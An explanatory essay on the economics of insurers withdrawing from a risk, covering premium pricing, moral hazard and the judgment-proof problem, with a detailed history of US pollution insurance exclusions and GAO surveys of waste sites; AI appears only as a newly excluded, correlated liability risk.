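# When Insurers Withdraw from a Risk: Pollution, Terrorism, Cyber Attack and AI

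## What an insurance price tells people about a risk, and what is lost without it

In an insurance contract, the insurer takes a fixed payment, the premium, and promises to pay for a loss if it happens. Businesses buy property insurance against damage to what they own, and liability insurance against compensation they may owe to people they harm. In the United States, liability insurers paid nearly all of that compensation in 1990, about $61 billion of $65 billion, according to figures that the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell cites in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000).

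Insurers sometimes refuse to cover a whole class of risk. In the 1950s no American insurer would take on the full liability of a nuclear power station, and in the 1980s American insurers stopped covering pollution. Many excluded terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and insurers have since excluded computer attacks from many ordinary policies. Since 2024 some have begun to exclude harm from artificial intelligence. Buyers lose protection, and victims may lose the only party with the money to pay them. Businesses may also lose an incentive to act more safely, if the price of cover had been providing one. Whether it had depends on how the insurer set the price and who paid it.

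### How an insurer sets a premium

Suppose an accident at a company's chemical plant would do $100 million of harm, all of it to neighbours, and the company must pay whether or not it was careless (lawyers call this strict liability). The chance of an accident is 3% a year. A second inspection crew would cost $1 million a year and reduce that chance to 1%. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the cost of an accident, is $3 million a year without the crew and $1 million with it. Since the crew reduces the expected loss by $2 million a year, twice what it costs, anyone who bore all the costs would hire it.

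An insurer starts from the same expected loss. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) says the insurer then adds a safety loading and a loading for expenses. The safety loading is needed because claims may exceed the average and because the estimate of the average may be wrong. For the plant with its second crew, the premium might be $1.3 million, of which $1 million is expected claims. The company pays the extra $0.3 million because it prefers a small certain cost to a small chance of ruin.

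The insurer can take on that chance because it has many customers. Suppose it covers 1,000 such plants, and an accident at one does not change the chance of an accident at another. It expects ten accidents a year, and in more than 95% of years the number will be between four and sixteen. The insurer therefore has a fairly steady expense, even though no single company could predict its own loss.

A risk-based premium rises and falls with each buyer's own likelihood and size of loss. Before loadings, the chemical company would pay $3 million without the crew and $1 million with it. The difference between those two quotations is a price signal that measures, in dollars, the danger of the plant and the value of the crew.

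A policy's coverage matters as much as its price. A general liability policy, the standard business policy for injury to others or damage to their property, is worded broadly and then narrowed by exclusions, clauses that remove a named kind of loss. A new kind of loss that nobody had in mind when drafting the policy may therefore be covered until somebody writes an exclusion. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have usually charged nothing for it because nobody estimated it. The alternative is affirmative cover, in which the insurer names the new loss and agrees to pay for it.

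Many exclusions do not mean that insurers are withdrawing from a risk. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, such as a company's considered decision to ignore a safety rule. Shavell explains that covering such acts would raise the premium by more than the buyer would spend on avoiding them, and that a buyer who controls its own conduct runs no risk by going without the cover. Exclusions of pollution or terrorism, by contrast, take away protection that careful buyers wanted.

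Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy. *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*, by Cutler and Zeckhauser, describes how insurers use it to pass on concentrated risks. The chemical company's insurer might keep the first $20 million of any claim and pay a reinsurer to carry the other $80 million. If the reinsurer excludes chemical accidents at the next renewal, the insurer must carry the whole $100 million or stop selling the policy. A decision by a handful of reinsurers can therefore leave buyers without coverage, even though most of those buyers have never heard of them.

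### Why insurers leave

The usual checklist is the nine criteria that Baruch Berliner of the Swiss Reinsurance Company proposed in 1982 for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones. Biener and colleagues list them as follows.

| Group | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses are independent of one another and predictable |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive it |
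| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate |
| Actuarial | Loss exposure | Enough loss events each year |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Buyers' hidden knowledge and hidden carelessness are not excessive |
| Market | Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it |
| Market | Cover limits | Buyers accept them |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover fits society's values |
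| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover |

Few risks fully pass every test, and insurers cover many that don't. In practice, a risk becomes uninsurable when the lowest price an insurer will accept is higher than the most a buyer will pay. Four problems create this gap.

One is that the insurer does not know the odds. Ten plants running for ten years give an insurer a hundred plant-years of records. If the true chance of an accident is 3% a year, those records will still show one accident or none about one time in five, and the insurer could easily mistake dangerous plants for safe ones. An insurer that cannot tell whether a plant's chance is 1% or 5% has to set a price that assumes a chance well above 1%. That price drives away the owners of safe plants and leaves the insurer with the dangerous ones, so its customers are riskier than its average estimate. This is adverse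 selection, the "hidden knowledge" in the table. Biener and colleagues report that insurers facing uncertain computer losses raised deductibles, the part of a loss that the buyer bears, and cut maximum cover until the policies were of little use to corporate risk managers. They add that fast technical change can make old loss records misleading, so waiting for more data may not solve the problem.

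Correlated loss, where one cause brings claims from many policyholders at once, is a bigger problem for pricing. Suppose all 1,000 plants depend on the same faulty valve and fail together in one year out of a hundred. Each plant's expected loss is still $1 million, and the insurer still collects $1.3 billion a year, but in the bad year it faces claims of $100 billion. Ninety-nine years of premiums would cover those claims, but the bad year may come before the insurer has collected enough. Correlation is a matter of degree. Of the 994 computer-related losses that Biener and colleagues drew from a database of business losses, 16.8% were connected with a loss at another firm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) singles out correlation as the truly new obstacle to insuring AI, since one fault in a widely used model could produce claims from many insurers'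 customers at once.

Some risks also have no maximum loss. Insurers usually limit how much a single policy pays, which leaves the insured company or its victims to bear any loss above the limit. These limits protect the insurer less when one event triggers thousands of policies and each pays its full limit.

The law can change after a liability insurer sets its price, since a policy sold this year covers judgments that courts may hand down decades later. If courts come to award $200 million for an accident that used to cost $100 million, the $1 million of expected claims in the premium should have been $2 million, and the insurer will have made the same mistake in every such policy it sold. *Insurance and Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser 1995) counts the American "liability revolution" as a catastrophe for this reason. It built up over many years from human activity, without any single disaster.

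### Five firms and one precaution

An old objection to insurance is that people who know someone else will pay for a loss have less reason to prevent it, an effect economists call moral hazard. Shavell recounts that Europeans at the start of the nineteenth century would have thought liability insurance immoral for this reason, and the Soviet Union later banned it outright. If insurance had no other effect on safety, every withdrawal by insurers would make the world safer.

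The chemical plant example shows when this holds. In the table, each owner faces the same accident and the same choice about the second crew, and compares the $1 million cost with its own saving. The figures leave out loadings and are based on the assumption that owners care only about average cost.

| Owner of the plant | Yearly cost of the risk to the owner, without the crew | With the crew | Saving | Hires the crew? |
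|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, informed, uninsured | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Pays a risk-based premium | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Belongs to a flat-price fund | The fee | The same fee | Nothing | No |
| Uninsured, with $30 million of assets | $0.9 million | $0.3 million | $0.6 million | No |
| Solvent, uninsured, thinks the risk a tenth as large | $0.3 million, as it believes | $0.1 million, as it believes | $0.2 million | No |

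The flat-price fund is a pure case of moral hazard. If one of its 100 members hires the crew, the fund's expected claims fall by $2 million a year, but that member's fee falls by only $20,000, far less than the $1 million the crew costs. If every member hired a crew, each would spend $2 million in total instead of $3 million, but no member has a financial reason to go first.

The owner with $30 million of assets is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little to pay for the harm it may cause. It cannot lose more than it has, so a $100 million accident would cost it only $30 million. Any uninsured owner with less than $50 million makes the same choice, since cutting the chance of losing $50 million by two percentage points is worth exactly $1 million.

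The last owner could pay in full and is wrong only about the odds. Such owners may be common. Berliner (1984) argued in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* that the great majority of people deal with their anxiety by persuading themselves that nothing catastrophic can happen to them, and so leave catastrophes uninsured.

If insurers then exclude chemical accidents, a solvent and informed owner who had flat-price cover gains a motive worth $2 million a year to hire the crew, which makes the plant safer. If the same owner had been paying a risk-based premium, its conduct does not change, because the crew now reduces its expected liability by as much as it used to reduce the premium. Safety suffers when an owner that is judgment-proof or underrates the danger had hired the crew only because a risk-based premium (or an insurer's insistence) made it worthwhile.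 That owner will now let the crew go.

Shavell reaches a matching result for a legal ban on liability insurance, which has the same effect on buyers as insurers withdrawing. A ban tends to raise care when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. When insurers can observe this and the law makes full cover compulsory, a ban can only do damage, provided that those who cause harm do not escape liability. Even when a ban raises care, careful owners must carry a risk they would have paid to insure against, and some may give up a worthwhile business as a result.

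Insurers who cannot watch their customers can limit moral hazard more crudely, by selling less than full cover. Suppose the insurer cannot tell whether the owner has hired the crew. If it covers $40 million of the $100 million, the owner still has $60 million at stake. The crew then reduces the owner's expected loss by $1.2 million a year, which is more than its $1 million in wages, so the owner hires it. The insurer, knowing this, can charge for a 1% chance of paying $40 million, which is $0.4 million. The premium, the crew's wages and the owner's own expected loss of $0.6 million add up to $2 million, against $3 million for full cover with no crew. This remedy assumes that the owner could pay the $60 million.

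### Why a firm with few assets goes without

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* why an owner with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause will seldom buy enough insurance. In his example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims.

The same ratio holds for the plant. Uninsured and without the crew, the owner with $30 million faces an expected cost of $0.9 million a year. Full cover at a risk-based premium would cost $1 million a year, and the owner would have to spend another $1 million on the crew to qualify for that premium. Buying cover and hiring the crew therefore costs $1.1 million a year more than doing neither, which is probably more than even a nervous owner would pay for peace of mind.

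A smaller policy would not help the owner either. If it has $50 million of cover and $30 million of its own, an accident costing $100 million still bankrupts it, and the premiums it paid benefit only the neighbours. In Shavell's model, where every accident is the same size, the owner therefore buys either full cover or none. He notes that when losses vary, a modest policy can be worth buying because it protects the firm against the accidents it could survive. That is presumably why many small firms carry some insurance, with limits far below the worst damage they could cause.

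Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews a complication found by the economist Beard. A nearly insolvent firm gets safety at a discount, because its victims would take the money in an accident if the firm hadn't already spent it. The discount shrinks as accidents become rarer, and for the plant it is tiny. An owner who spends $1 million on the crew has $29 million left to lose instead of $30 million, and at a 1% chance of an accident each year, that difference is worth $10,000 a year.

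The liability rule matters more. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, so hiring the crew would free the owner from liability. The owner then compares $1 million with 3% of its assets instead of 2%, and the wealth at which it hires the crew falls from $50 million to about $33 million. Shavell proves the general version of this result. An owner with $30 million would still not hire the crew, because 3% of its assets is only $900,000.

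Lawmakers can impose a financial responsibility rule, which requires a business to prove that it can pay for the harm it may cause, through insurance or some other permitted means. If the owner must hold full cover and the insurer prices by risk, the crew again saves $2 million and the owner hires it. If the insurer cannot see the crew, the rule can weaken the owner's motive to take care. An uninsured owner would take a cheaper precaution that cost $0.5 million a year and had the same effect on the odds, since it saves $0.6 million. With compulsory full cover at a flat price, the owner would no longer have that motive. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, states the general principle that insurance requirements tend to improve care where insurers can observe it and reduce it where they cannot.

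Minimum asset requirements and safety regulation are both imperfect substitutes for insurance. A rule that only firms with $100 million in assets may run such a plant would shut out owners who could easily pay $1 million a year for the expected harm. A safety regulator could order the second crew. The owner with $30 million would then run the plant safely but still leave its neighbours with $0.7 million a year of expected loss that it never pays for, so too many such plants would operate. Shavell makes both points and suspects that some combination of policies would work best.

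All of this applies to large companies too. Shavell's running example is an electric utility with a nuclear plant, and Trout observes that even firms with considerable assets, as the leading AI developers have, become judgment-proof if a catastrophe is large enough.

### Four losses, not one

People who say that a withdrawal of cover does harm may mean the loss of any of four things, and a given withdrawal doesn't necessarily take away all four.

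The most obvious loss when insurers withdraw is compensation for victims. If an accident does $100 million of harm and the plant's owner has only $30 million, the neighbours are left $70 million short. An owner with enough money to pay in full must do so with or without insurance, so in that case victims lose no compensation. Victims can also buy their own health or property insurance, but this does little to make the plant safer, because health insurers don't base premiums on whether a customer lives near a hazardous plant.

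A premium gives information about a risk only if it is based on that risk, so none is lost when a flat-price fund ends. A risk-based price is of no use as information to an owner who already knows the risk, but it could teach a great deal to one who thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size. However, that owner puts the plant's expected loss at $0.3 million a year, and may well respond to a $3 million quote by deciding that insurers overcharge and going uninsured. The quote affects the owner's precautions if the owner treats it as evidence, or if a law or lender requires cover. An owner who has to buy cover will pay $1 million for a crew to get a $2 million discount, even without believing the insurer's estimate of the risk.

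Insurers can use inspections and conditions of cover without a fine-grained price, or set a fine-grained price without using either. An insurer may refuse to sell unless the plant has a second crew. It may also send an engineer to inspect the plant, though these visits stop when cover ends. Or it may check only after an accident and refuse to pay if the crew was missing. Shavell notes that this can give the owner as good a motive to keep the crew as a risk-based premium would.

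The fourth loss is pooled claims data. Each plant owner sees only its own accidents, and may see none in thirty years. An insurer of 1,000 plants sees ten a year, with the cause and cost of each, and insurers share these records through jointly owned rating bureaus. Once an exclusion is in force, accidents continue but nobody files a claim, so the record stops. Safety does not suffer that year, but an insurer that later wants to return has no data from which to work out a price. A withdrawal that began because insurers knew too little about a risk can therefore keep them from learning more.

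### Can insurers make their customers safer than they would be uninsured?

Some scholars argue that inspections, conditions and prices do much more than keep moral hazard in check. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than government does. Their shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, gives their reasoning. Once an insurer has the premium, it gains from every accident that does not happen. It has claims records that no single customer has and, unlike a government agency, it loses money if it judges risk badly. A regulator must require the second crew at every plant or at none, whereas an insurer can quote one premium with the crew and another without and let each owner decide, so that the crews go where they cost least and prevent the most harm.

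Some insurers try to reduce the risks they cover. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill handles waste. American car insurers pay for an institute that crash-tests new models and publishes the ratings. Insurers often take 20% off the premium of a driver who fits LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. LoJack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, and without a discount too few drivers would buy it. *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, sorts such activities into seven kinds, including risk-based pricing, contract design, research and dealings with public regulators.

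Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that this picture is too hopeful. Insurance gives people less reason to be careful, and most of what insurers do about safety restores only part of that lost care. They call this damage control, and say it counts as regulation only if losses end up lower than they would have been with no insurance at all. Trout lists the failures critics have pointed to: insurers who did not control moral hazard, who could not coordinate with one another, who underpriced risk to win customers, and who encouraged box-ticking or the concealment of information to protect policyholders from liability. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but presents the critics' case fairly.) A single insurer gains when its own customers become safer, but *The Dark Side of Insurance* raises the suspicion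 that insurers as a group have no long-term interest in a world with little risk, because their business depends on it.

Abraham and Schwarcz are surely right about the solvent, informed owner, who hires the crew even without insurance, so an insurer can at best leave that decision unchanged. The other two owners in the table do not hire the crew when uninsured, so an insurer could improve on what they do. Trout generalizes that insurance can reduce harm below the uninsured level only where something already distorts the motive for care, such as limited assets, overconfidence or the expectation of a government bailout, and only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Neither camp disputes that this sometimes happens, but they disagree about how often.

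Ben-Shahar and Logue's better examples fit the rule fairly well. Many drivers could never pay for the worst harm they might cause, and the law usually makes them insure. American states likewise make employers insure against injuries to their workers. The Cato Institute version cites direct evidence that premiums tied to an employer's own injury record have made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Such measurements are scarce, but owners of underground fuel tanks closely matched two rows of the table. Some were in state funds that charged a flat price, while others paid private insurers premiums based on risk.

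## Pollution: the exclusion of 1986 and the slow return of cover

Tank owners had to look for special pollution cover because the standard American general liability policy had excluded almost all pollution since 1986. Before 1970 the policy did not mention pollution, so a factory that contaminated a neighbour's well could claim for it as for any other accident. Insurers reworded the policy in the early 1970s and again in 1986 to remove this "silent" cover, but they kept receiving claims under the old policies for decades.

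### The "sudden and accidental" exception

The standard policy of 1966 covered "occurrences", defined as accidents, including exposure to harmful conditions, that led to injury or damage the policyholder neither expected nor intended (Adler and Broiles, *The Pollution Exclusion*, 1986). Insurers thought this definition left out companies that knowingly dumped waste. But according to *Claims Made Bites* (2025), a broker's blog post for PLUS, an association of liability insurance professionals, courts asked whether the company had meant to cause the harm, and companies seldom had. A manufacturer that deliberately poured solvent into a pit, without expecting it to reach anybody's drinking water, could still claim.

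Insurers began adding a pollution exclusion in June 1970, and by 1973 most standard policies contained it. It removed cover for injury or damage from the release of smoke, chemicals, waste and other pollutants into the ground, air or water, unless the release was "sudden and accidental". Insurers intended to pay for a burst tank but not for a landfill that leaked for twenty years.

New York made such an exclusion compulsory for businesses in 1971. Governor Nelson Rockefeller argued that a company protected by a small annual premium might go on polluting, but might stop if it had to risk the full penalty. This moral hazard argument holds for a company that can afford the penalty and knows the danger. Adler and Broiles, who take the insurers' side, believe that the exclusion served the same social purpose in other states. Insurers gave a plainer reason to the General Accounting Office (GAO),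 which investigates for Congress. They had begun to see how much pollution claims might cost them, according to GAO's *Issues Surrounding Insurance Availability* (1987).

Coverage now depended on the word "sudden". Chemicals seeping from a municipal landfill in Jackson Township, New Jersey, had contaminated 97 wells, and in 1982 a state court held that the township's insurer had to defend it in the resulting lawsuit. Many courts decided that a sudden release need not be instantaneous, and several took the word to mean "unexpected", which can easily describe a slow leak. In 1983 a court in Washington State found a contradiction between a policy's definition of an occurrence, which included continuing conditions, and its exclusion of releases that were not sudden. The court thought both readings of the policy were reasonable and therefore called it ambiguous. Courts often resolve an ambiguity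 in the policyholder's favour because the insurer wrote the contract.

Other courts took "sudden" to mean "abrupt", and insurers won. In *Cleaning Up the Environmental Liability Insurance Mess*, Abraham (1993) counted six states with the "unexpected" reading and five with the "abrupt" one. (Abraham had sometimes consulted for policyholders in such cases.) Insurers had used the same standard sentence nationwide, but the cover they had sold depended on which state's law applied.

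The most a policy could pay also depended on how a court counted occurrences. In another case over the Jackson Township landfill, the policy paid up to $500,000 for each occurrence. The court could count the township's separate mistakes, which included choosing a bad site, digging below the water table and failing to inspect incoming tank trucks, or it could count the 97 wells, which at $500,000 each would come to $48.5 million. The court did not choose, since either count was high enough to cover the residents' award. The case was still on appeal when GAO described it, but insurers whose policies had no yearly maximum could see that they might owe many times the limit for a single occurrence.

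### How waste buried in 1962 became a claim in 1985

An occurrence policy pays for harm that happens during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. Suppose a company buries solvent in 1962. The solvent reaches a neighbour's well in 1968 and starts to damage the neighbour's liver in 1972. A doctor diagnoses the illness in 1979, and the neighbour sues in 1985. GAO found courts using four different rules to decide which year's insurer pays. Some would choose the insurer of 1968, when the exposure began, some the insurer of 1972, when the injury began, and some the insurer of 1979, when the illness became apparent. Others would involve every insurer from 1968 to 1979. Refusing to renew the policy in 1985 would not release any of these insurers from liability under the earlier policies.

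In 1980 Congress added to companies' existing liabilities by passing the Superfund law (officially the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act) to clean up abandoned waste sites. The law charges the cost to past and present owners and operators of a site, to the companies whose waste ended up there, and to some of the firms that transported it. The liability is strict and retroactive, so a company must pay for what it did before 1980, even if it was careful. It is also usually joint and several, which means the government can recover the whole cost from any one liable party.

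Suppose the company in the example had sent its solvent to a dump that dozens of other firms used. If those firms have since gone bankrupt, it may have to pay for cleaning up their waste too. An insurer pricing this company's risk therefore needs to know about all the other users of the dump, including how financially sound they are.

Abraham reports that the national priority list had over 1,200 sites, that cleaning one up cost more than $30 million on average, and that estimates of the eventual total ran to several hundred billion dollars. Industrial companies claimed on the general liability policies they had been buying for decades. Insurers refused to pay, and many of the companies sued. One lawsuit could involve policies from ten, twenty or thirty different years, with a dozen or more insurers in each year. Standard policies covered "damages", and courts disagreed on whether that included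 cleanup bills, which counted in California but not in Maine.

A premium set in 1962 included nothing for a liability that Congress created eighteen years later. It was much less clear how much insurers would lose. GAO collected details of 200 pollution claims that insurers had closed in 1985 and found a median payment of only $5,000. But insurers still had more than 11,900 claims open at the end of that year, and they maintained that the closed claims were small because they were the easy ones. GAO concluded that it could not project the final cost.

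### The exclusion of 1986

Reinsurers withdrew before most insurers did. In January 1984 a leading London reinsurance pool stopped accepting pollution risks, and other reinsurers followed over the next year, according to GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988). Several insurers then left the market or reduced their cover.

The standard general liability policy of 1986 dropped the "sudden and accidental" exception. Its exclusion applied to the actual, alleged or threatened release of pollutants from premises that the policyholder owned or rented, from waste sites it used, and from waste in transit. It also applied to releases at places where the policyholder's contractors had brought pollutants for their work. A separate paragraph excluded the cost of obeying government orders to test for or clean up pollution. "Pollutants" meant any solid, liquid, gaseous or thermal irritant or contaminant. The policy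 no longer covered pollution from a tank that burst on a factory's own land, which the 1973 wording had covered.

Lawyers call this the absolute pollution exclusion, but it had gaps. *Beware of "Absolutes"* (Masters and Kazanjian, 2001) quotes what the industry told state regulators when it asked them to approve the wording. Masters and Kazanjian are lawyers arguing for policyholders, but the transcripts support them. A manager of the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard policies, told New Jersey officials, "It is not an absolute exclusion." Policyholders kept some cover for harm from products they had sold and work they had finished. A company that made storage tanks could still claim if one of its tanks leaked on a customer's land. In Texas, a regulator asked about a child injured by spilled bleach in a grocery shop. The insurers' representative replied that nobody would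 apply the exclusion to such a case, but admitted that "We have overdrafted the exclusion."

Insurers later applied the exclusion to cases far from industrial waste. Wolverton (1998), in *Responsible for Pollution?*, collects disputes over carbon monoxide from household heaters, fumes from floor sealant and mercury that a child spilled in a home. Some courts limited the exclusion to environmental or industrial pollution, but most enforced it as written. More recently, according to the PLUS post, an insurer used it to refuse a claim from an environmental consultant whose whole business was looking for pollutants, and who had failed to find contamination on a property. An exclusion that insurers draft in a hurry to avoid one kind of loss can also remove cover for others.

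In 1985 New Jersey's deputy insurance commissioner rejected an early version of the exclusion from the insurer Aetna, partly because Aetna was reducing cover without reducing its rates. The state eventually approved the 1986 wording, also without a rate reduction. If the old premiums had included a charge for pollution, buyers were now paying it for nothing. More probably there had been no separate charge. In that case factory owners had never been able to tell from their general liability premiums how much their pollution risk was worth, so the exclusion removed their protection without removing a price signal.

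Insurers said they withdrew when they did because of Superfund and the courts, but critics blamed the insurers' own pricing. Interest rates were very high in the early 1980s, and insurers had cut premiums and accepted poor risks to get money to invest. Claims and expenses exceeded premiums in every year from 1980 to 1985, and from 1984 investment income no longer made up the difference. GAO thought both explanations were partly true. The industry's profits recovered strongly in 1986 but the market for pollution cover did not, so the business cycle can't fully explain the withdrawal. Pollution cover was also easy to give up, because separate pollution policies brought in less than half of one per cent of property and casualty premiums in 1985.

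### What happened at the landfills

Owners of hazardous waste sites were in the worst position because a federal financial responsibility rule applied to them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required each company to have $1 million of cover for any one sudden accident and $2 million a year. Companies that put waste in landfills, ponds or soil needed a further $3 million for any one case of gradual pollution and $6 million a year. Companies could meet these requirements by buying insurance or by passing a financial test showing they had enough assets of their own. In 1984 Congress ordered land disposal sites to close if they had done neither by 8 November 1985, a deadline that fell in the middle of the insurers' withdrawal.

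GAO could find no industry-wide figures on this insurance, so in 1987 it sent a questionnaire to all 1,667 non-federal sites that had registered with the EPA as land disposal facilities. Of the 1,268 sites that replied, 644, belonging to 494 companies, had disposed of hazardous waste on land between 1982 and 1986. GAO could not check the answers because it had promised anonymity, and some respondents could not say how much of their premium was for pollution. The totals below are for the sites that replied, and the costs are medians.

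| Pollution covered | Year | Insurers | Policies | Total yearly cover | Cost per $1,000 of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 1982 | 7 | 14 | $232 million | $1.20 |
| Gradual | 1984 | 19 | 76 | $1,394 million | $2.70 |
| Gradual | 1986 | 12 | 17 | $212 million | $13.17 |
| Sudden | 1982 | 35 | 120 | $2,871 million | $3.33 |
| Sudden | 1984 | 42 | 180 | $5,044 million | $2.60 |
| Sudden | 1986 | 31 | 70 | $1,355 million | $20.50 |
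| Both in one policy | 1982 | 22 | 34 | $519 million | $5.00 |
| Both in one policy | 1984 | 33 | 70 | $978 million | $3.00 |
| Both in one policy | 1986 | 17 | 57 | $1,008 million | $19.63 |

GAO reported in its summary that the average cost of all pollution cover rose from $2.77 to $17.77 per $1,000 between 1984 and 1986. Each figure is a simple average of that year's three medians, so it gives a fair idea of the rise but is not a price any buyer paid. A company that bought the legal minimum of $8 million a year in a combined policy would have paid about $24,000 at the 1984 median and about $157,000 at the 1986 median.

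The table shows that cover that included gradual pollution fell by about half in two years, from about $2.4 billion to $1.2 billion, while the legal requirement did not change. The number of policies providing this cover fell from 146 to 74. Separate gradual policies fell more steeply, from 76 to 17, but this exaggerates the overall loss because most of the combined policies, which also covered gradual pollution, survived.

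Other insurers took on few of the customers who had lost cover. One insurer had 20 policies for gradual pollution in 1985 and only one in 1986, and its competitors picked up just four of the other 19. Of the twelve insurers still selling separate gradual cover in 1986, eight had sold only one policy each.

Eight companies with 27 sites met the legal requirement for cover with fronting policies. Suppose a landfill owner needs $6 million of cover and buys a policy with a $6 million deductible. If seepage harms the neighbours, the insurer pays them and then recovers the full amount from the owner, usually through a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay on the owner's behalf. The neighbours can be sure of their money up to the limit, which is what the EPA wanted. But the owner bears the entire loss, as it would without insurance, and also pays a fee for the arrangement. GAO had reported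 in 1987 that the two largest hazardous waste disposal companies in the country had such arrangements, which neither company regarded as insurance.

### Did the sites become safer?

From 1982 to 1984, about two-thirds of the companies in the survey relied at least partly on insurance to satisfy the rule. By 1986 only 42% did, and most used the financial test. A company that passes the test and has no insurance resembles the solvent owner in the chemical plant example, if it understands the danger. But the test measured only assets, not whether the company understood the danger, and a company with just enough assets to pass could still be judgment-proof against a large disaster.

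Adler and Broiles complain that courts rewarded irresponsible companies by making insurers pay for old pollution. They have a point about waste that companies were still burying in 1986. But most of the disputed sites had been polluted long before the courts ruled, so the rulings could not have changed what companies did there.

About a third of the sites covered by replies to GAO's survey had left the land disposal business since 1982. GAO asked owners to score each reason for leaving from 0 (not important) to 2 (very important). Small companies (sales of $50 million or less) gave an average of 1.4 to both their failure to find insurance and federal regulation. Large companies gave 0.5 to insurance and 1.7 to regulation. Yet small and large companies left at nearly the same rate, so it is hard to say how many sites would have stayed open if insurance had been available.

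Some of the closures may have been a good thing. In *Hazardous Waste* (1994), a follow-up six years later, GAO thought it likely that some companies that closed for lack of insurance had not been running safe sites. In those cases, insurers' refusals shut down unsafe sites, as a regulator might have. But a closed landfill still contains its waste, and the American International Group (AIG), the only company actively selling pollution insurance in 1987, would not cover closed hazardous waste facilities because nobody was actively managing them.

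The shortage also affected firms that were trying to reduce pollution. In 1987 GAO interviewed 11 firms that had joined an EPA programme to test new cleanup technology. One had dropped out because it could not get pollution insurance, and three were relying on the EPA to cover their liability. Other studies from those years found that companies were slow to adopt cleaner methods mainly because new plant was expensive, so insurance was probably a smaller obstacle.

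No one in this literature measured leaks before and after insurers withdrew. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the same sites faced new permits and groundwater monitoring at the same time. A fall in pollution could have come from the regulation or from the withdrawal.

The loss of information is easier to establish, although much of that information had never existed. Insurers had recorded pollution claims together with their other liability claims, and only one of the insurance executives GAO interviewed in 1988 could produce a loss history for pollution alone. Much of the separate pollution cover came from insurers that were not licensed in the buyer's state and did not have to report to its regulators. The Insurance Services Office had just begun to collect figures and thought they might never be good enough to set prices. GAO tried to judge whether the new premiums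 were reasonable but had to give up. A landfill owner whose new quotation was seven times the last one could not tell whether the insurer had raised the price because it had learned something about landfills or only out of fear.

GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987) asked Congress to consider making insurers or polluters report what they paid. It also asked the EPA to set dates for a wider financial responsibility rule, which would have covered factories and other businesses with Superfund risks. The report's follow-up notes list both proposals as closed and not implemented. The EPA said the market for environmental insurance was too limited, and it would not impose the rule until the market had grown. But the market lacked customers and claims records, and the rule might have supplied both.

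### A different product comes back

Insurers had been selling separate pollution policies since 1977, nine years before the absolute exclusion. Cover later returned in this form, known as affirmative cover. The new policies differed from the old general liability policy in ways that addressed particular fears.

The biggest change was in timing. A claims-made policy pays only for claims made during the policy year. If waste leaks in 1985 and the neighbours make a claim in 1988, the company needs a policy for 1988, not 1985. Most such policies also exclude harm from before a set "retroactive date". In a recent example from the PLUS post, a petroleum company was sued during the policy year over pollutants it had spilled from the 1950s to the 1990s. The insurer owed nothing because the policy's retroactive date was 2001.

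This largely protects insurers from another Superfund. If Congress creates a new liability, the insurer can raise its price or leave at the next renewal, with only a year's policies at stake. The policyholder now carries the risk of a change in the law.

Insurers also wanted to inspect the site. Adler and Broiles describe how an applicant paid for an engineering survey, which the insurer used to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. The resulting premium was based on pollution risk, unlike that of the old general liability policy, but the estimate of risk was rough. According to GAO, the surveys could do little more than rank a site or classify its risk as low, average or high, and applicants' records of past dumping and groundwater were often incomplete. AIG attributed its survival to strict surveys and said competitors had been careless about them.

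Some industries tried to insure themselves. The waste companies' trade association planned a jointly owned insurer in the mid-1980s but abandoned it because the industry's few very large companies and many small ones could not agree on how much each should pay in. Another group, for very large companies, gave up in 1987 when its intended members would not provide the starting capital. Two groups for small and medium-sized firms were still trying to open that year, months behind schedule.

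By 1991 more pollution cover was available, but competition among insurers had not increased much. For its follow-up, published in 1994, GAO surveyed a random sample of 674 facilities that treated, stored or disposed of hazardous waste, and 76% replied. The respondents named 24 insurers, but one AIG company provided nearly 77% of the cover and the next largest insurer only 4%. The others included insurers that sold pollution cover only as a favour to existing customers, or sold only fronting policies.

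For land disposal companies, which GAO could compare with those in its earlier survey, insurance had not become cheaper or easier to find. The median cost of combined cover had risen from $19.63 to $25.41 per $1,000, about the same after inflation. Companies rated the difficulty of finding enough cover at 4.3 on a five-point scale, up from 3.9 five years before. The share using fronting policies had risen from 1.6% to 5.9%. The EPA had by then begun to accept bank letters of credit, trust funds and other guarantees in place of insurance, but this had not made the companies less dependent on insurers.

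Insurers' conditions for cover are more encouraging for those who think that insurance can improve safety. Insurers required an environmental assessment for 80% of the facilities that obtained cover, a site inspection for 55%, and proof of acceptable management, such as better safety and security measures, for 50%. In 1975, insurers rarely asked factories for any of this. GAO did not investigate whether the facilities polluted less as a result. The conditions also applied only to companies that bought insurance, about a third of those subject to the rule.

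### Was cover unavailable, or only expensive?

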